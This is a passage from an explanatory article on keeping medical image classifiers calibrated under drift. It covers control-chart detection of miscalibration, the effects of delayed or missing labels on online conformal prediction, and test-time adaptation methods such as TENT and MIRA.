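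A detector can also flag unfamiliar kinds of input. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses a control chart that accumulates evidence of miscalibration and signals when the total passes a limit. The researchers left birds and planes out of an image classifier's training and calibration data. The chart gave no signal during 3,500 familiar images, then signalled after birds and planes made up half the stream. This worked only when the chart was set to detect the right kind of error, so a hospital monitoring a classifier may need several charts.

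### When labels are late or missing

All these corrections except reweighting for class frequencies need labels soon after the predictions. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four AI systems in clinical use. Labels took one to three days to arrive for a system that predicted transfers to intensive care, but two to eight weeks for another that needed confirmed diagnoses. The systems' calibration slopes fell from about 1.0 before deployment to between 0.69 and 0.89 after the first six months. The slope is the multiplier a that best fits the outcomes, so one system's slope of 0.71 corresponds to a temperature of 1.4.

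If the skin clinic photographs 50 cases a day and biopsy results take three weeks, its newest label is 1,050 cases old. In the sliding-window example, this delay adds 10.5 points of lag, whatever window is chosen.

Delay also weakens the theoretical guarantees. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves, for a method similar to adaptive conformal inference, that the step-size constants in the bound grow by a factor of D when labels arrive up to D rounds late. If the same change applies to the bound above, a delay of 1,000 cases raises it from 0.9 to 10.9 points after 10,000 cases. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) instead runs n copies of its algorithm in turn, one for each round of delay, so that each copy receives the label for its previous case before it handles another. Each copy learns from only 1/n of the cases, and the bound on the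 total excess loss grows by a factor of n^(1/3), which is ten for a delay of 1,000.

Operational records can give an earlier warning. In Kopanitsa's study, calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or data arrived late, and both problems were visible at the time of prediction. Such problems can prompt a check, but they don't show how much to adjust the confidence.

If a hospital refers only images with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor, it gets no labels for the confident predictions, where a network that has lost accuracy on earlier data is most overconfident. A doctor could also check a random 5% of the high-confidence images, with each counted 20 times in the fit to represent the unchecked ones. Treatment can also distort the labels, because, as Van Calster and colleagues note, a risk score looks too high afterwards if it led doctors to prevent the event.

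Old classes may also be too rare to recalibrate from the stream. If vascular lesions make up 1% of new cases, a window of 300 contains about three, and collecting 50 takes about 5,000 cases. A calibration buffer can supply the missing examples if vascular lesions still look the same and the hospital weights the examples by current class frequencies.

### Adapting without any labels

Test-time adaptation changes the network itself while it is in use, using only unlabelled inputs. TENT, a widely used method, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions. This adjustment has the opposite aim to the entropy penalty that Li and colleagues tested, and it raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that TENT tripled the calibration error on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. The error kept growing as adaptation continued,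 even though the type of noise stayed the same.

*MIRA* (2026) tries to prevent this by adding small random changes to the last layer and measuring how much the predictions disagree. It gives less weight to unstable or low-confidence images before lowering the entropy of the predictions. This improved both accuracy and calibration on several benchmarks of shifted images. The method assumes that only the inputs change and the list of classes stays fixed. After forgetting, a network may misclassify old images by large, stable margins, and small changes to its last layer would then cause little disagreement.
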